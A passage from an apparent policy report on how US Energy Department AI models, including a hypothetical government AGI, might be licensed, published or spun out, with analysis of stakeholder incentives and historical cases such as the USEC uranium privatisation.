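The agreement also requires the partners to assess a model's safety and red-team it before release if it could enable harmful capabilities, such as designing pathogens or attacking critical infrastructure. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. Every released model also needs a document describing its intended uses, limitations and known risks. Safety and misuse restrictions can continue after the agreement ends.

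These are useful powers, and an AGI would almost certainly count as high-risk. But the agreement doesn't require the partners to withhold a high-risk model, and it doesn't set a level of danger at which they must stop. The partners also do the safety assessment themselves. If the laboratory wanted a scientific success and the company wanted customers, both might be reluctant to find a reason for delay.

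Withholding a model from the public would not by itself end the award winner's duty to provide it through the cloud, because the partners' agreement must meet the award's requirements. The partners could probably fulfill this duty without releasing the model to the public by giving approved scientists limited access. If even that were too risky, the department would have to change the award.

### The agreement that commits partners to publishing weights

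A team that works with a department laboratory can also sign a "bridge agreement", which connects the laboratory's operating contract to the partner's award. The agreement cites the CRADA statute as its authority and records that the laboratory has offered the partner an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field. The department provides one version for use with a data use agreement and another for use on its own.

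The standalone version comes closest to requiring an open-weight release. The partners agree to claim copyright in everything they generate, explicitly including the model's weights, and to use an open-source licence so the public can have the results once they are final. They also agree not to exchange any proprietary information. If weights turn out not to be copyrightable, the partners could still publish them.

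This version has no exception for high-risk models. A partner worried about a model could refuse to agree on a licence, or object during the 30-day review before publication, but the publishing partner only has to consider the objection. Both partners and the government also have unlimited rights in the results, so one of them might publish the weights even if a partner had pulled out.

The laboratory would still have to follow its operating contract, which normally gives the department two weeks to object to an open-source release. Export controls also apply. Otherwise, it is up to the partners to recognise, before they sign the agreement, that their model might be too dangerous to publish.

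Most partners in this position will probably be universities or companies that already wanted to publish. A frontier developer is unlikely to sign an agreement that gives everyone unlimited rights in its results. But the agreement is short and simple, so a small team in a hurry might choose it without thinking much about how capable the model could become.

### Foreign partners and public release

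The proprietary data terms and the data use agreement both restrict transfers to foreigners. Under the "U.S. First Deployment" rule, an award winner needs the department's written approval to share non-public data or transfer intellectual property to foreign-owned or foreign-controlled organisations. The rule lasts until two years after the award ends. A separate bar, with no end date, covers organisations tied to countries of concern. These currently include China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus, and the department can add others.

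Both restrictions make an exception for a free, nonexclusive licence to the general public. For a company that wanted to share its unpublished model, the results would be rather odd:

| What the company wants to do | Does it need the department's approval under these clauses? |
|---|---|
| License the model privately to a fully American company | No |
| License the model privately to a British company | Yes, until two years after the award ends |
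| License the model privately to a Chinese state-owned company | Yes, with no end date |
| Publish the model under a free licence that anyone can use | Apparently not |

A company would therefore need approval to let the British government's AI Security Institute examine its unpublished weights, but could apparently publish the same weights without approval, making them available to anyone, including the Chinese military. The U.S. First Deployment rule might also cover a private deal with an American start-up that has a foreign shareholder, because the proprietary terms refer to any foreign "ownership, interest, or control".

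The exception makes more sense as industrial policy. If a company licensed its model to one foreign competitor, that competitor might get an advantage that American firms lacked. A free public licence gives American firms the same access as everyone else. The exception also protects ordinary scientific publishing, which would be almost impossible if researchers had to check who might read their work. But the clauses would not keep a dangerous model from hostile governments if it were released under a free public licence, which is when the most people could get it.

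The wording of the bar on countries of concern leaves some doubt about whether a company may publish model weights. The exception to the U.S. First Deployment rule covers a public licence of "Intellectual Property or Non-Public Data", while the exception to the bar mentions only intellectual property, which the agreements define as inventions, copyrights and trademarks. If weights have no copyright, one could argue that publishing them falls outside the exception and would give Chinese organisations access to non-public data. The department probably didn't intend this, since its other templates encourage open release, but a careful company would ask the department before publishing.

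Export law applies separately, and the award winner is responsible for complying with it. Any transfer of technology from the project must be consistent with the Commerce Department's export regulations. If those regulations restricted a model, the exception for public licences would not make it legal to publish the model.

The department intends the agreements for "unclassified, publicly releasable research", but they also allow for results that turn out to be sensitive. If a team thinks something it has produced needs to be classified, it must send the material to the department by registered mail and restrict access while officials review it. For most subjects, the agreement requires this restriction for no more than 30 days after the department receives the material, even if officials haven't replied. This would be a short time to evaluate a frontier model, and the review wouldn't help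 with a dangerous model that didn't meet the criteria for classification.

### Genesis-Science-1 and the open models programme

The department has also decided to publish some models as a matter of policy. On 7 August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. It said it wanted to lower the barriers to advanced AI "for the public good", and it did not present the programme as a statutory requirement. Publishing the weights goes further than section 50404 requires, since the department could comply by letting scientists use the models through the cloud.

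Its first model will be Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with Arcee AI, an American company that specialises in open-weight models. Arcee has worked on every stage of building a model, from preparing data to deployment. Its largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only part of the network at a time. The laboratories supply scientists and realistic research problems.

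The Department of Energy (2026) invited universities, companies and laboratories to offer scientific text, code and datasets for training, along with tests and expert demonstrations. It also asked for existing open-weight models that others could build on, and for offers of computing capacity. The first applications for training data were due on 14 August, and successful applicants had until 28 August to deliver. The department expects new deadlines every three months.

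Contributors propose terms for the use of their material. They get credit in the technical report and early access to the model for evaluation. The department reviews each proposal for scientific fit, rights and handling, evaluation readiness, and technical integration before making a final selection. The review has no separate stage for misuse, though officials could raise it when they consider how to handle the material. The review covers what goes into the models, but the department has not described a comparable process for deciding whether a finished model is safe to publish.

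The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the release will include the weights, a technical report and some demonstration material. It doesn't name a licence for the weights, and neither does the launch announcement. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have released the model.

The reasons for releasing weights are mostly practical. A laboratory with its own copy can run the model on its own computers instead of relying on a company's online service, adapt it to a specialised field, and keep the same version for years so that researchers can repeat old work. The department could provide the same benefits without releasing the weights publicly, by sharing them privately among the laboratories, although outside researchers would then miss out.

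### How Genesis models differ from an AGI

Genesis-Science-1 is supposed to help with work such as modernising old scientific code, running simulations and analysing experiments. It will write programs and use software tools, so it could be useful outside science, but the department is training it for particular kinds of research, not as a general system. Arcee is much smaller than the frontier developers, and nothing in the department's plans suggests that Genesis-Science-1 will compete with their best systems.

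Some Genesis models are narrower still. The Department of Energy says that GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, will simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. Publishing such a model would carry some risk, because an attacker might use it to look for weak points in the grid, but it couldn't help them design a pathogen or commit fraud. An attacker with an AGI's weights could potentially do all three, and the government could not get the weights back.

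The controls on Genesis-Science-1 would also be less effective for an AGI whose weights the government had published. In the department's own systems, Genesis-Science-1 will use approved tools in isolated environments, and people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. The department acknowledges that open weights don't remove the need for such controls, and that each institution using the model must design and enforce its own. A university laboratory would probably do so, but someone who downloaded the weights to misuse them would not, and could try to train away any safeguards in the model itself.

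The department's willingness to publish Genesis-Science-1 is therefore weak evidence of whether it would publish an AGI. Publishing a scientific model has few downsides for the government and helps many researchers, but the same officials might decide against publishing a system that could help people build weapons. They are more likely to reuse the paperwork, because officials under time pressure tend to use forms that lawyers have already approved. If they reused these forms for an AGI, they would need to avoid the bridge agreement that commits partners to publishing weights, and rewrite the high-risk clause to require withholding a dangerous model rather than just allow it. They would also need to change the standard milestone, which makes providing the model to scientists a condition of finishing the work.

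## Who would gain from licences and spin-outs?

AI companies would gain the most if the government licensed a frontier model or let its staff build companies around one. The people who run and staff the laboratories have weaker financial reasons to push for either. Federal law caps what government inventors can earn from a licence, and the contractors that run laboratories generally have to spend licence income there. The laboratories could gain a lot, because they keep most of that income.

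### Operating contractors

A company that runs a federal laboratory recovers its costs and earns a fee. Much of the fee can depend on an annual evaluation, so the evaluation plan is a good guide to the company's financial incentives.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear weapons. Its contractor, a company whose owners include the University of California and Bechtel, can earn about $59.8 million in award fee for fiscal year 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, divides the money like this:

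| Goal | Award fee | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $23.9 million | 40% |
| Operations, including security | $9.0 million | 15% |
| Leadership | $9.0 million | 15% |
| Global nuclear security | $6.0 million | 10% |
| Science and technology, including technology transfer | $6.0 million | 10% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $6.0 million | 10% |

One of the science goal's three objectives covers technology transfer, along with research partnerships, AI applications and federal publishing rules. NNSA does not weight the objectives separately. If they counted equally, this one would be worth about $2 million, or 3.3% of the award fee, and technology transfer would account for only part of that.

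A serious security failure could cost the contractor much more. NNSA can limit all of the contractor's ratings after a significant safety or security event, and one official sets the final fee unilaterally. A contractor that cared only about its fee would therefore worry more about someone stealing a model's weights than about finding customers for them.

Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear energy laboratory, has a more commercial outlook. In its transfer report for 2022, Idaho National Laboratory (2023) called deploying its technology for industry "our number one goal" and counted 483 active licences. The Department of Energy's evaluators put less emphasis on technology transfer. The laboratory's evaluation plan for fiscal year 2026, in the department's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*, gives 60% of the weight to accomplishing the laboratory's mission. Under that goal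 it lists 13 main factors, such as the impact of research results, and nine others, including technology transfer, that evaluators "may" consider.

Contractors also care about keeping their contracts. The Department of Energy ties both the fee and the length of the contract to performance at the ten laboratories its Office of Science oversees, and it publishes the grades. The contractor in Idaho has held its contract since 2004, and the current term runs to 2029. A few more years on a contract could easily be worth more to a contractor than a good score on technology transfer.

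The contractor generally has to spend licence income at the laboratory, so this income does not make up for the small share of the fee. The Department of Energy requires a plan for the money each year and an account of how the contractor used it.

Contractors have a lot of influence, since they decide which inventions to patent, advertise and license. An AI company that ran a laboratory might use this influence differently from a traditional contractor, because it could care much more about getting the technology for its own products than about the fee. This is presumably why licences to a contractor's affiliates normally need the department's approval.

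### How much federal laboratories earn from licences

The latest government-wide figures are for fiscal year 2020. NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2020* (2022) covers 11 agencies, which together had 8,865 active licences and 13,271 active CRADAs. The licences brought in $95.2 million, down from $173 million four years earlier. The Department of Health and Human Services earned $54 million of this and the Energy Department $25 million.

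These figures are old, but NIST has not published a newer summary, according to *Knowledge and Technology Transfer* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Individual agencies publish more recent numbers. For example, the Department of the Interior (2026) reported 39 active licences and 31 CRADAs for fiscal year 2025.

Royalties are too small to be a plausible reason for running a national laboratory. Federal laboratories did $64.6 billion of research and development in fiscal year 2020, and licences earned them about 15 cents for every $100 they spent. Only 5,496 of the licences produced any income, and those averaged roughly $17,000 each.

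OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is about $109 million a day, more than all the federal laboratories earned from licences in a year. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its revenue is a poor guide to what it could afford to pay for a licence. Still, a government model good enough to compete with OpenAI's would be worth far more than anything the laboratories usually license.

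### Inventors

Federal employees get a share of the income from inventions they assign to the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of royalties received by Federal agencies* (2024), the agency pays the inventors the first $2,000 each year and at least 15% of the rest. Nobody can receive more than $150,000 a year unless the president approves it. The payments come on top of salary and continue after the inventor leaves.

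Suppose a company pays $10 million to license a training method that federal employees invented. If the money arrives in one year and the agency pays the minimum share, the inventors are due $2,000 plus 15% of the remaining $9,998,000, which comes to $1,501,700. But the cap can reduce this considerably:

| Inventors and payment | Each inventor gets | All inventors get |
|---|---|---|
| One inventor, $10 million at once | $150,000 | $150,000 |
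| Four equal inventors, $10 million at once | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Twelve equal inventors, $10 million at once | $125,142 | $1,501,700 |
| One inventor, $1 million a year for ten years | $150,000 a year | $1,500,000 |

The last row assumes that the inventor can't carry unpaid money over from one year to the next. A lone inventor would then get ten times as much from annual payments as from a lump sum, although the company pays the same total. This gives inventors a reason to prefer long licences, which could be awkward if the agency later wanted to end one for safety reasons.

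In the first row, the other $9.85 million goes to the agency's laboratories, and the one that produced the invention gets most of it. The laboratory can spend the money on research, training, licensing costs or rewards for staff, including those who develop "sensitive or classified technology", whether or not it has a commercial use. An agency could therefore use income from a safe invention to reward researchers whose models it kept secret. If the payment arrived in fiscal year 2027, the laboratory would have until 30 September 2029 to commit the money, and anything left would go to the Treasury.

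The statute covers income from inventions, so if a company paid for model weights but no patents, the researchers might have no right to a share.

The Department of Energy lets each contractor set its own policy for sharing royalties with employees, subject to the contracting officer's approval, and the clause has no fixed percentage or cap. An inventor at a contractor-run laboratory could therefore earn more than a federal employee from the same licence.

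Neither arrangement is likely to compete with owning part of a successful AI company. The cap on royalties doesn't apply to a founder's shares, so the more valuable a federal researcher's work becomes, the better a spin-out looks compared with a licence to someone else. Researchers can't approve their own licences or leave of absence, but the few who understand a frontier model well would be hard to replace, so a director might agree to a spin-out to stay on good terms with them.

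### Transfer offices

Transfer offices would gain because their job is to move technology out of government, and more licences and partnerships help them justify their staff and budgets. The Department of Energy (2025) reported that its central transfer office had grown from 17 people to 70 in four years and had sent Congress a plan in July 2024 to "transform commercialization" at the department.

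Under section 16391 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the office's head, the Chief Commercialization Officer, also reports directly to the energy secretary and is the secretary's principal adviser on technology transfer. Officials who wanted to keep a model inside the government would need similar access to argue their side. The office's statutory goals include national security, so its head could argue for caution too, but that would be an unusual use of the job.

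A transfer office still has to work with whichever part of the department paid for the research, and the funders may not want a licensing deal. In December 2024, *Policy Guidance* (Goff, 2024) told the national laboratories that the department's nuclear energy office preferred to dedicate technology it had funded to the public, or license it nonexclusively. The policy came in the last weeks of the Biden administration and may no longer be in force. If the funders of an AI project took the same view, they might press the laboratory to publish a model even though this would bring in no royalties.

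Publishing software is already normal at the Energy Department. NCSES counted almost 20,000 contributions by federal employees to software on GitHub, a website for sharing code, between 2009 and 2024, and the department's employees made 52% of them. Most of this was presumably ordinary scientific code, and publishing it was probably a good idea. But because publishing code is routine there, a proposal to publish a model would look familiar to its reviewers.

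### Universities

Universities play a large part in the government's current AI work. They led 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission awards, while national laboratories led 87 and companies led 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

A university can gain research money, publications, licence income and start-ups from such work. NCSES reports that US universities granted 7,813 new licences in 2024, and that founders started 962 companies to develop university technology. Both figures were below their recent peaks. Bayh-Dole makes universities share royalties with inventors and spend what is left on research or education, which could include a new laboratory building.

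Universities would have less influence over a state AI project than their share of Genesis awards suggests. Few could afford to train a frontier model, so they would be more likely to own a training method or a specialised scientific model than the main system. A university might also be divided internally, because its licensing office would see the value of an exclusive deal while its researchers would want a model they could download and study.

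### Partner companies

Companies could gain much more than licences from a government project. They could learn from its researchers, get data that nobody else has, and turn the scientists who use their tools into regular customers. A licence to a finished frontier model could also save years of work for a company behind its competitors.

The leading AI companies have already signed memorandums of understanding for the Genesis Mission. In December 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories, along with the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. Each signatory either had told the department it was interested or was already working with it.

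The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring companies, universities and others together. RTI International, the nonprofit research institute that runs it, describes working groups on subjects such as computing infrastructure and "AI model development and validation". The groups are meant to prepare members for joint projects, and the consortium also aims to turn promising technologies into "real-world solutions". Companies would therefore have regular chances to discuss new technology with government scientists long before anyone drafted a licence.

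In October 2026, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. The contributions may cost the companies less than their stated value, since unused computing time costs little to give away. But they are large compared with the department's own $293 million funding call for Genesis projects.

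That call also required large teams to include a private partner, and the department encouraged small teams to include one. The first 278 projects involved 157 companies, more than any other type of institution.

All this is good evidence that companies have access to the programme and an interest in its results, but not that they have influenced it improperly. The department openly invited them, and it needs chips and models that only companies can supply. It also set the requirement for large teams itself. However, officials who depend on a company's computing credits might find it harder to refuse its requests for better licence terms.

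Some advocates have openly asked for such terms. *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Foundation for American Innovation's filing to the department about Genesis, called for "privileged partnership tiers" that would put American companies first. The think tank wanted the national laboratories' supercomputers to serve as "exclusive American AI training grounds". It also asked the department to negotiate intellectual property terms that protect a firm's existing technology from broad government licences, and to base the government's rights on the share of the cost it pays.

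In its filing, the Foundation for American Innovation also proposed limits on who could use the technology. It wanted controls on foreign access to models trained with the department's data, and wanted partners that broke security rules to lose their rights. American companies could benefit under such a system while the weights stayed secret.

### Members of Congress

Members of Congress can claim credit for jobs and new companies in their states. NCSES found that 642 of the 962 university start-ups formed in 2024 were in the same state as the university. National laboratories tend to be major local employers, and teams from all 50 states responded to the Genesis funding call. A member whose state had a laboratory with a promising AI model might well want a company based on that model to form nearby.

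Congress exerts influence mostly through budgets and instructions to agencies. For example, the conference report on fiscal year 2020 funding directed the department to report on the value of a nonprofit foundation. The department hired the National Academy of Public Administration to study how such a foundation could promote technology transfer, and Congress authorised one in 2022. An individual member can't order a laboratory to grant a licence, but a laboratory would find it hard to ignore a question from someone on the committee that sets its budget.

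Congress also worries about technology going to the wrong people. GAO's *Actions Needed to Assess U.S. Manufacturing Policy and Protect Technology* (2024) responded to members who had asked about protecting Energy Department technology from foreign acquisition. Many members would probably support a licence to an American company but oppose an open-weight release that China could download.

### Would a frontier model make the incentives stronger?

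A frontier model would make little difference to a federal inventor's royalties, which are capped at $150,000 whether a licence brings in $10 million or $10 billion. A contractor's award fee also doesn't rise with licence income, although evaluators might give the contractor better grades for a famous success. These incentives are weak because of legal rules, not because past inventions were worth little, so they should stay fairly weak unless the rules change.

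The laboratory's incentive to license its patents could become much stronger. Suppose a contractor-run laboratory with a $2 billion budget made $1 billion in a year from patent licences, after expenses and payments to inventors. Under the 15% rule in its contract, it would pay the Treasury $135 million and keep $865 million. That is more than 40% of its normal budget, and about 35 times what the whole Energy Department earned from licences in fiscal year 2020. A director could use the money to hire researchers and buy computers without waiting for Congress to provide it.

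The rule for agencies with federally staffed laboratories is stricter above its threshold. If an agency's royalties exceed 5% of its budget after it pays the inventors, it gives the Treasury 75% of the excess. An agency with a $10 billion budget and $1 billion in royalties left after paying inventors would send $375 million to the Treasury and keep $625 million, which most officials would probably still want.

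Patents alone might not earn this much, because a frontier model's most valuable part is its weights. It is less clear who could license the weights or where the money would go. Budget officials might also prefer to sell a whole programme and collect the money at once, as the government did with uranium enrichment.

Companies' incentives would change the most. A firm might spend a little time and money seeking a licence for a better battery, but it could justify an enormous lobbying effort to get an AGI or to keep a competitor from getting one. The low licence income of the past is therefore weak evidence about how hard companies would lobby.

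### Who would want to hold the model back?

The same party could support one kind of transfer and fight another. Their likely positions are roughly these:

| Party | Exclusive licence to one company | Licences to several companies | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | For, if the price is high | For, and it depends less on one customer | Mixed, because it gets recognition but no royalties |
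| The company offered a licence | For | Less keen, because rivals get the model too | Against, if it sells access to its own models |
| Rival AI companies | Against | For, if they get a licence | For if they are behind, against if they are ahead |
| Chip makers | Little interest | For, because more companies would need chips | For, because anyone running the model needs chips |
| University researchers | Against, if they lose access | Mixed | For |
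| Members of Congress | For, if the company is in their state | For | Divided, because foreign rivals could use it |

Opposition from leading AI companies could be a serious obstacle to publishing a government model. A free, taxpayer-funded model would compete directly with their products. They might not mind a model that simulates the electric grid, but a general model would be a much bigger threat to their business. They could also object that publishing it was dangerous. That objection might be correct and sincere, but officials would have trouble telling how much of it was commercially motivated.

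Chip makers have less reason to object. Nvidia and AMD promised $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion for the Genesis consortium, and they can profit from a model whoever owns it. Industry could therefore split over transfer, with model developers asking for secrecy or their own licence and hardware companies happy to see the weights published.

The operating contractor might have its own reasons to be cautious about licensing an AI model. At Livermore, the contractor's award fee depends far more on nuclear weapons work than on technology transfer. If licensing a model could damage the department's trust in the contractor's security, the contractor would have good reason to keep it in the laboratory.

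## What happened when earlier government technologies went to industry?

After the reforms of the 1980s, national laboratories patented more, and companies that valued their joint agreements with laboratories did more research of their own. These results reveal little about dangerous technology, so individual cases are more useful there. After the government sold its uranium enrichment business, it struggled to control the resulting company, which it relied on for national security. It took back the Landsat satellites after commercialisation failed, but it could not take back the software that the National Security Agency has published.

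### Patents at the national laboratories

Jaffe and Lerner (2001), in *Reinventing public R&D*, studied 23 Energy Department laboratories that universities, companies and other contractors ran between 1977 and 1997. They started with a list of 6,479 patents that didn't directly identify which laboratory each one came from, so they matched patents to laboratories, mostly by contract number and sometimes by where the inventor lived. This left 4,956 patents that they were fairly confident had come from the laboratories.

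The laboratories filed about 200 successful patent applications in 1981 and more than 450 in 1993. Their research spending fell over the same period, so patents per research dollar more than doubled and caught up with the rate at universities. The increase began in 1988, soon after Congress let federally staffed laboratories sign CRADAs and negotiate licences. After adjusting for differences between laboratories, Jaffe and Lerner estimated the rise in patenting from 1987 onwards at about 50%, but their coefficient of 0.51 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to about 67%.

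A laboratory can get more patents by filing for trivial inventions, so Jaffe and Lerner also counted how often later patents cited each patent. University patents were cited less often as their number grew in the 1980s. The laboratories' patents had always been cited slightly less than average, but their citation rate did not fall overall.

The cause of the increase is less clear. Jaffe and Lerner mostly compared the years before and after 1987, and other things changed in that period. The end of the Cold War left the weapons laboratories looking for new missions, according to The Scientist's *In Hot Pursuit Of Post-Cold War Survival, Weapons Labs Seek Industrial Partnerships*. *Public science and public innovation* (2011) attributes increased activity to the financial incentives in the 1986 Act and to the laboratories' own spending on technology transfer. If that is right, money probably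 contributed more to the increase than the instruction to "strive" to transfer technology did.

Laboratories that did more national security work did not patent significantly less than others, but they signed fewer cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). A government AI project with a security mission might therefore file many patents while doing relatively little joint research with companies.

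### A contract that rewarded licensing

The Idaho laboratory shows how much a contract can matter. In 1994 the Energy Department chose a group led by Lockheed as the laboratory's new operator. Lockheed gave up several million dollars of its annual fee in return for 20% of the laboratory's licensing revenue, rising to 35% once the total passed $2 million. One of its partners promised a $10 million venture fund for spin-outs.

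The laboratory produced one start-up in the three fiscal years before 1995 and 22 in the next three. But researchers who wanted exclusive licenses still faced a slow review, and some entrepreneurs thought the contract encouraged Lockheed to favor large companies that could pay more up front.

By late 1997, Lockheed had earned about $130,000 from its share, only a few percent of the fees it had given up. In 1998 the department decided to put the contract out to bid again. It rated Lockheed's technology transfer work highly but was unhappy about worker safety and a failed cleanup project.

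Under the same terms, if an AGI laboratory earned $1 billion from licences, its operator's share would be almost $350 million, compared with the $59.8 million award fee available at Livermore. An agency that wanted its operator to be cautious about releasing a model should avoid a contract like Idaho's.

### CRADAs and company research

*The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003) examined technology transfer from the companies' side. It covered 220 industrial research laboratories belonging to 115 firms that made chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment or motor vehicles. It used research managers' ratings of how important CRADAs and other links with federal laboratories were to them.

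CRADAs mattered more than any other link between company and federal laboratories. Company laboratories with a CRADA patented more, spent more of their firms' own money on research, and devoted more resources to working with federal laboratories. In those without one, patenting stayed about the same, and only government-funded research increased. Adams and colleagues think CRADAs work better because both sides have to put effort into them.

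The economist David Mowery is more cautious. In *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*, he points out that the researchers measured managers' opinions of CRADAs, not how many their firms had signed, what these had cost or how many had failed. The sample also left out small and new firms. And companies that already do a lot of research may get more out of CRADAs, in which case the agreements would not have caused all the extra patents.

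Other evidence suggests that most CRADAs don't lead to a product. Mowery describes a study by Barry Bozeman and Michael Crow of more than 330 projects between companies and large federal laboratories. CRADAs were considerably less likely than other arrangements to lead to a product, and Bozeman and Crow suspected that politicians had pushed laboratories to sign too many. SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, reports newer figures from three Defense Department laboratories. Of 628 CRADAs completed between 1996 and 2018, 168 (27%) had led to sales by the industry partner. More than half of the $8.7 billion in sales went to the US military.

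None of these researchers tried to measure harm. If a company had licensed a dangerous technique, patented improvements to it and sold it worldwide, the transfer would have counted as a success, while a laboratory that wisely kept it secret would have looked unproductive. The figures are also averages over thousands of mostly modest inventions, so they are a poor guide to what would happen with one extremely powerful technology.

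### Joint projects at a weapons laboratory

Lawrence Livermore got $55 million from the Energy Department in 1994 alone for joint projects with industry. Over a few years it took on almost 200 of these projects, most of them small. *Improving the effectiveness of public-private R&D collaboration* (Ham and Mowery, 1998) examines five of Livermore's CRADAs from this period, drawing on interviews with staff at the lab and the firms. Each CRADA was with a single firm, and the budgets ranged from less than $1 million to more than $20 million.

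According to Mowery's later summary, the results varied widely. Approval took so long that some projects sat idle for months after the scientists had agreed on their goals, and the goals had often changed by the time work started. Several projects ran out of money as soon as there was a prototype, just when the company needed help turning it into a product. Some Livermore staff kept helping informally, without a budget. One partner, a small firm, lacked the technical and management skills to set realistic goals, and its product failed.

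Some of the work also fitted poorly with the laboratory's defence mission. Because the department paid for part of each project, laboratory staff had a reason to promote Livermore to companies even in fields where it had little expertise. In several cases, researchers ended up doing short-term "job-shop" work that did little for the laboratory's own programmes. Gottlieb notes in *Weapons Labs* that the Galvin Commission, which reviewed the national laboratories, warned them about this. After Congress cut the funding in 1995, Livermore dropped most of the projects that were only loosely related to its mission.

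Mowery thinks a later CRADA was better designed. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola began paying Livermore and two other national laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits on computer chips. The companies provided $250 million over three years and set the research agenda. They had the money and engineers to use the results, and the work was difficult enough to keep weapons scientists' skills sharp.

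But none of the three companies made lithography machines, so another company had to turn the research into a product. ASML, a Dutch firm that joined the programme in 1999, eventually did. It is now the only maker of machines based on that research, which the most advanced AI chips depend on, and the United States needs the Dutch government's cooperation to keep them out of China. The transfer was a great success by the usual measures, but it left a foreign company in control of a critical technology.

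A government AI project would probably avoid some of Livermore's problems. Its partners would be rich and technically strong, and building the model would be its mission rather than a distraction. However, Livermore's partners needed years of engineering to turn a prototype into a product. A trained model needs much less, so the practical difficulties that held back many of Livermore's transfers would do little to slow the model's spread.

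### The sale of the uranium enrichment business

Nuclear power plants need enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Weapons need uranium enriched much further. The US government ran its own enrichment plants for decades. In 1992 Congress created a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to take over the business, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to privatise the company.

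That law was much firmer than the technology transfer statutes. According to the U.S. Code, USEC's board "shall transfer" the government's interest to the private sector, with the Treasury secretary's approval. The sale had to leave a viable company, keep the enrichment plants running and protect a reliable domestic uranium industry. Within those limits, it also had to raise as much money as possible. The conditions did not mention USEC's other job, buying uranium from Russian nuclear weapons.

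The United States had agreed in 1993 to buy 500 metric tons of this uranium over 20 years, to keep it from terrorists and hostile governments. Russia would dilute it into reactor fuel, and USEC would buy the fuel and resell it to power plants. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) puts the expected payments to Russia at about $12 billion.

USEC made the same product itself, so every Russian shipment took business from its own plants. Falkenrath (1996) criticised the company's conflicts of interest before the sale. Thomas Neff, the MIT researcher who first proposed the Russian deal, gave an example in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*. In 1996 Russia asked USEC to buy uranium equivalent to 18 tons of weapons material in 1997. USEC offered to buy 12 tons and asked US officials to approve that amount without telling them about Russia's request. Neff estimated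 that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the deal collapsed.

Neff was defending his own idea, and the conflict already existed in 1996, when USEC was still a government company. But privatisation made it harder to manage. The government could have told a company it owned to buy Russian uranium at a loss, whereas private shareholders expected a profit. USEC told GAO that its priority was to remain profitable.

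USEC went public on 28 July 1998. The government received nearly $1.9 billion from the sale and kept another $1.2 billion from the company's accounts. To make USEC more valuable, the Energy Department had given it about 73 million pounds of natural uranium. USEC planned to sell this uranium in the same market where Russia needed to sell its own, and the expected glut lowered price forecasts.

Neff had warned national security officials about the problem in May. In June Senator Pete Domenici, who had helped write the privatisation law, told the White House that the administration should consider the new circumstances before deciding to sell. The Treasury went ahead anyway. Five weeks after the sale, President Yeltsin told President Clinton he would end the deal. Clinton talked him out of it, and Congress then provided $325 million, about 17% of what the government had received from the sale,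 to buy the uranium that Russia had been unable to sell.

**The threat to resign.** In 1999 USEC considered giving up its role in the Russian uranium deal unless the government paid it $200 million. It was still making money on the uranium, but less than it had expected because prices were falling. The energy secretary replied that USEC's figures did not justify the request. A committee of officials was supposed to have written a procedure for replacing USEC but had not done so.

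USEC decided in December to stay. GAO says the company received no payment, but the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the decision followed a $115 million subsidy. Officials continued to have trouble getting information from the company. GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2006) describes a complaint that USEC's delays in providing data were hindering oversight of a separate agreement to clean up contaminated uranium.

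USEC had promised to keep both of its uranium enrichment plants open until 2005, unless certain exceptions applied, such as its credit rating falling below investment grade. Its rating fell below that level in February 2000, and in June it announced that it would stop enriching uranium at its Ohio plant. The Energy Department then planned to spend $630 million on measures that included keeping the plant ready to restart.

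USEC had also received exclusive commercial rights to a laser enrichment method that the government had spent more than $1.7 billion developing. USEC suspended work on it less than a year after the sale. The company stopped enrichment at its last plant, in Kentucky, in 2013. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. By then the only large commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States belonged to a European company.

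The Russian deal survived the sale, and by the end of 2013 Russia had delivered fuel made from all 500 tons of uranium, which would have been enough for about 20,000 warheads. Officials told GAO that USEC had performed satisfactorily as the government's agent. USEC had old, expensive plants and efficient foreign competitors, so it might have struggled under government ownership too. But the government had sold USEC without properly working out how to protect a security programme that depended on it.

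An exclusive licence for a government-built AGI could create the same kind of dependence. If agencies relied on the licensee to defend their computer networks, for example, the company could ask for more money or threaten to end the service. It would also know more than officials about its costs and how the model behaved.

The government could protect itself by keeping a copy of the weights and enough staff and computers to run them, which would probably be easier than keeping a spare enrichment plant. But the weights would be harder to control, because the licensee, a disloyal employee or a thief could copy them very quickly. The government still owned the uranium enrichment plants that USEC leased, and copying one would have taken far longer.

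### The return of Landsat

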